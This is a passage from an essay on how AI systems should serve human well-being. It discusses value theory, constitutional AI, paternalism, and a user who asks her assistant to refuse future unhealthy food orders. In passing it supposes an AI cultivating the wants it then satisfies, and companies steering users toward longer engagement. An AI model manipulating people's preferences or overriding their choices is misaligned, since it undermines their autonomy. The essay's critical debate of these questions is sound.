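Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, is more definite about what can't be traded away. She warns that an AI system may become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, so that people's choices no longer show what benefits them. She proposes measuring value by how much something adds to people's lasting capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Below certain critical thresholds, a gain in one respect can't make up for a loss in another. A system that left people unable to direct their own lives would therefore fail, even if it gave them more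 of what they wanted. Ruan doesn't yet specify where the thresholds lie, and her theory, like Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence, needs a baseline.

Developers can also write down what a system should do, instead of leaving everything to a score. Laukkonen and colleagues describe two such methods. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written charter of principles. Behavioural specifications, such as OpenAI's, combine broad objectives with more detailed rules and ways to settle conflicts between them. A written rule can distinguish between helping someone get what she wants and changing what she wants, even when both would raise her satisfaction equally. Outsiders can also check the system against the rule. But the company usually writes the rule, which makes it harder to avoid asking what gives the rule its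 authority.

### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who builds a system to serve people's well-being instead of their wishes has to decide what is good for those people, which critics can reasonably call paternalism. Such a system might keep urging the monk to save for a pension, even though he has always wanted to live in poverty. If it discounts adaptive preferences, it might also treat a deaf woman's wish to remain deaf as a symptom of deprivation. That would repeat the mistake Barnes warns against, and the woman would have less chance to argue back.

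The number of users makes the charge more serious. A doctor with odd ideas about the good life affects a few thousand patients, who can go elsewhere. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, so a few companies' ideas about well-being could influence people in every culture at once. Commercial pressures also often conflict with users' well-being, as Carroll and colleagues note. A company that profits from long conversations has a motive to decide that they are good for people.

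Nor can a paternalist system justify itself by pointing out that users are grateful afterwards. It may be the reason they are grateful.

Laukkonen and colleagues take the charge seriously and reply that users and communities should choose for themselves what a system helps them pursue. One person could choose a tool that simply follows instructions, while another could authorise a system to hold her to her long-term goals. They compare this to hiring a lawyer or doctor, whose judgement we want because it is better than ours, though we still make the final decision.

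This answers much of the charge, since guidance a person asks for isn't imposed on her. But her choice of system is itself a preference, and the company that sells the systems can influence it. She also gives her consent at a particular time. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her some fast food, so she has authorised both the refusal and the order.

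A different reply is that a system can respect requests without aiming to maximise how many are satisfied. A librarian who fetches the book a reader asks for respects her choice. He isn't trying to maximise the number of satisfied readers, so he has no reason to persuade her to stop wanting rare books or to want the ones already on his desk. An AI system could likewise treat the woman's requests as her own decisions, and not count changing them as success. It would then have no incentive to erase or instil desires, and it wouldn't need its own theory of what is good for her to explain why it shouldn't.

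This seems to me the best answer to the costed example, but such a system is harder to build than to describe. If developers train it on users' ratings, they again reward it for satisfaction, whatever rules they have written. The librarian does have a goal of some kind, since he tries to find the right edition. An assistant that acts on its own initiative needs some idea of what would help, and the standards of its role have to supply that idea where preference satisfaction does not.

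Respecting requests also means little if people gradually lose the ability to want anything else. That is a reason to protect their ability to revise what they want, as the good assistant and Kanwal and Tran's rule about keeping options open both do. A system might tell people about alternatives, disclose when it is trying to persuade them, and avoid cutting them off from friends who disagree with it. Protecting that ability requires far fewer assumptions about the good life than a full theory of well-being. A banker and an artist can both use the freedom to reconsider. If the girl who left school at twelve had kept that freedom, she could have returned to engineering or chosen her household knowing what she was giving up.

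It isn't neutral, though, because some people want to close off their own options, as a monk does when he takes vows, and as Alice did when she asked her assistant to refuse her. She can't bind herself if the assistant always obeys her latest request, and she can't change her mind if it always obeys the earlier one. The assistant might remind her of what she asked for, wait a day, and then order the food if she still wants it. This compromise makes one evening's choice for her, but she could reasonably have agreed to it in advance, and she still decides how she eats.
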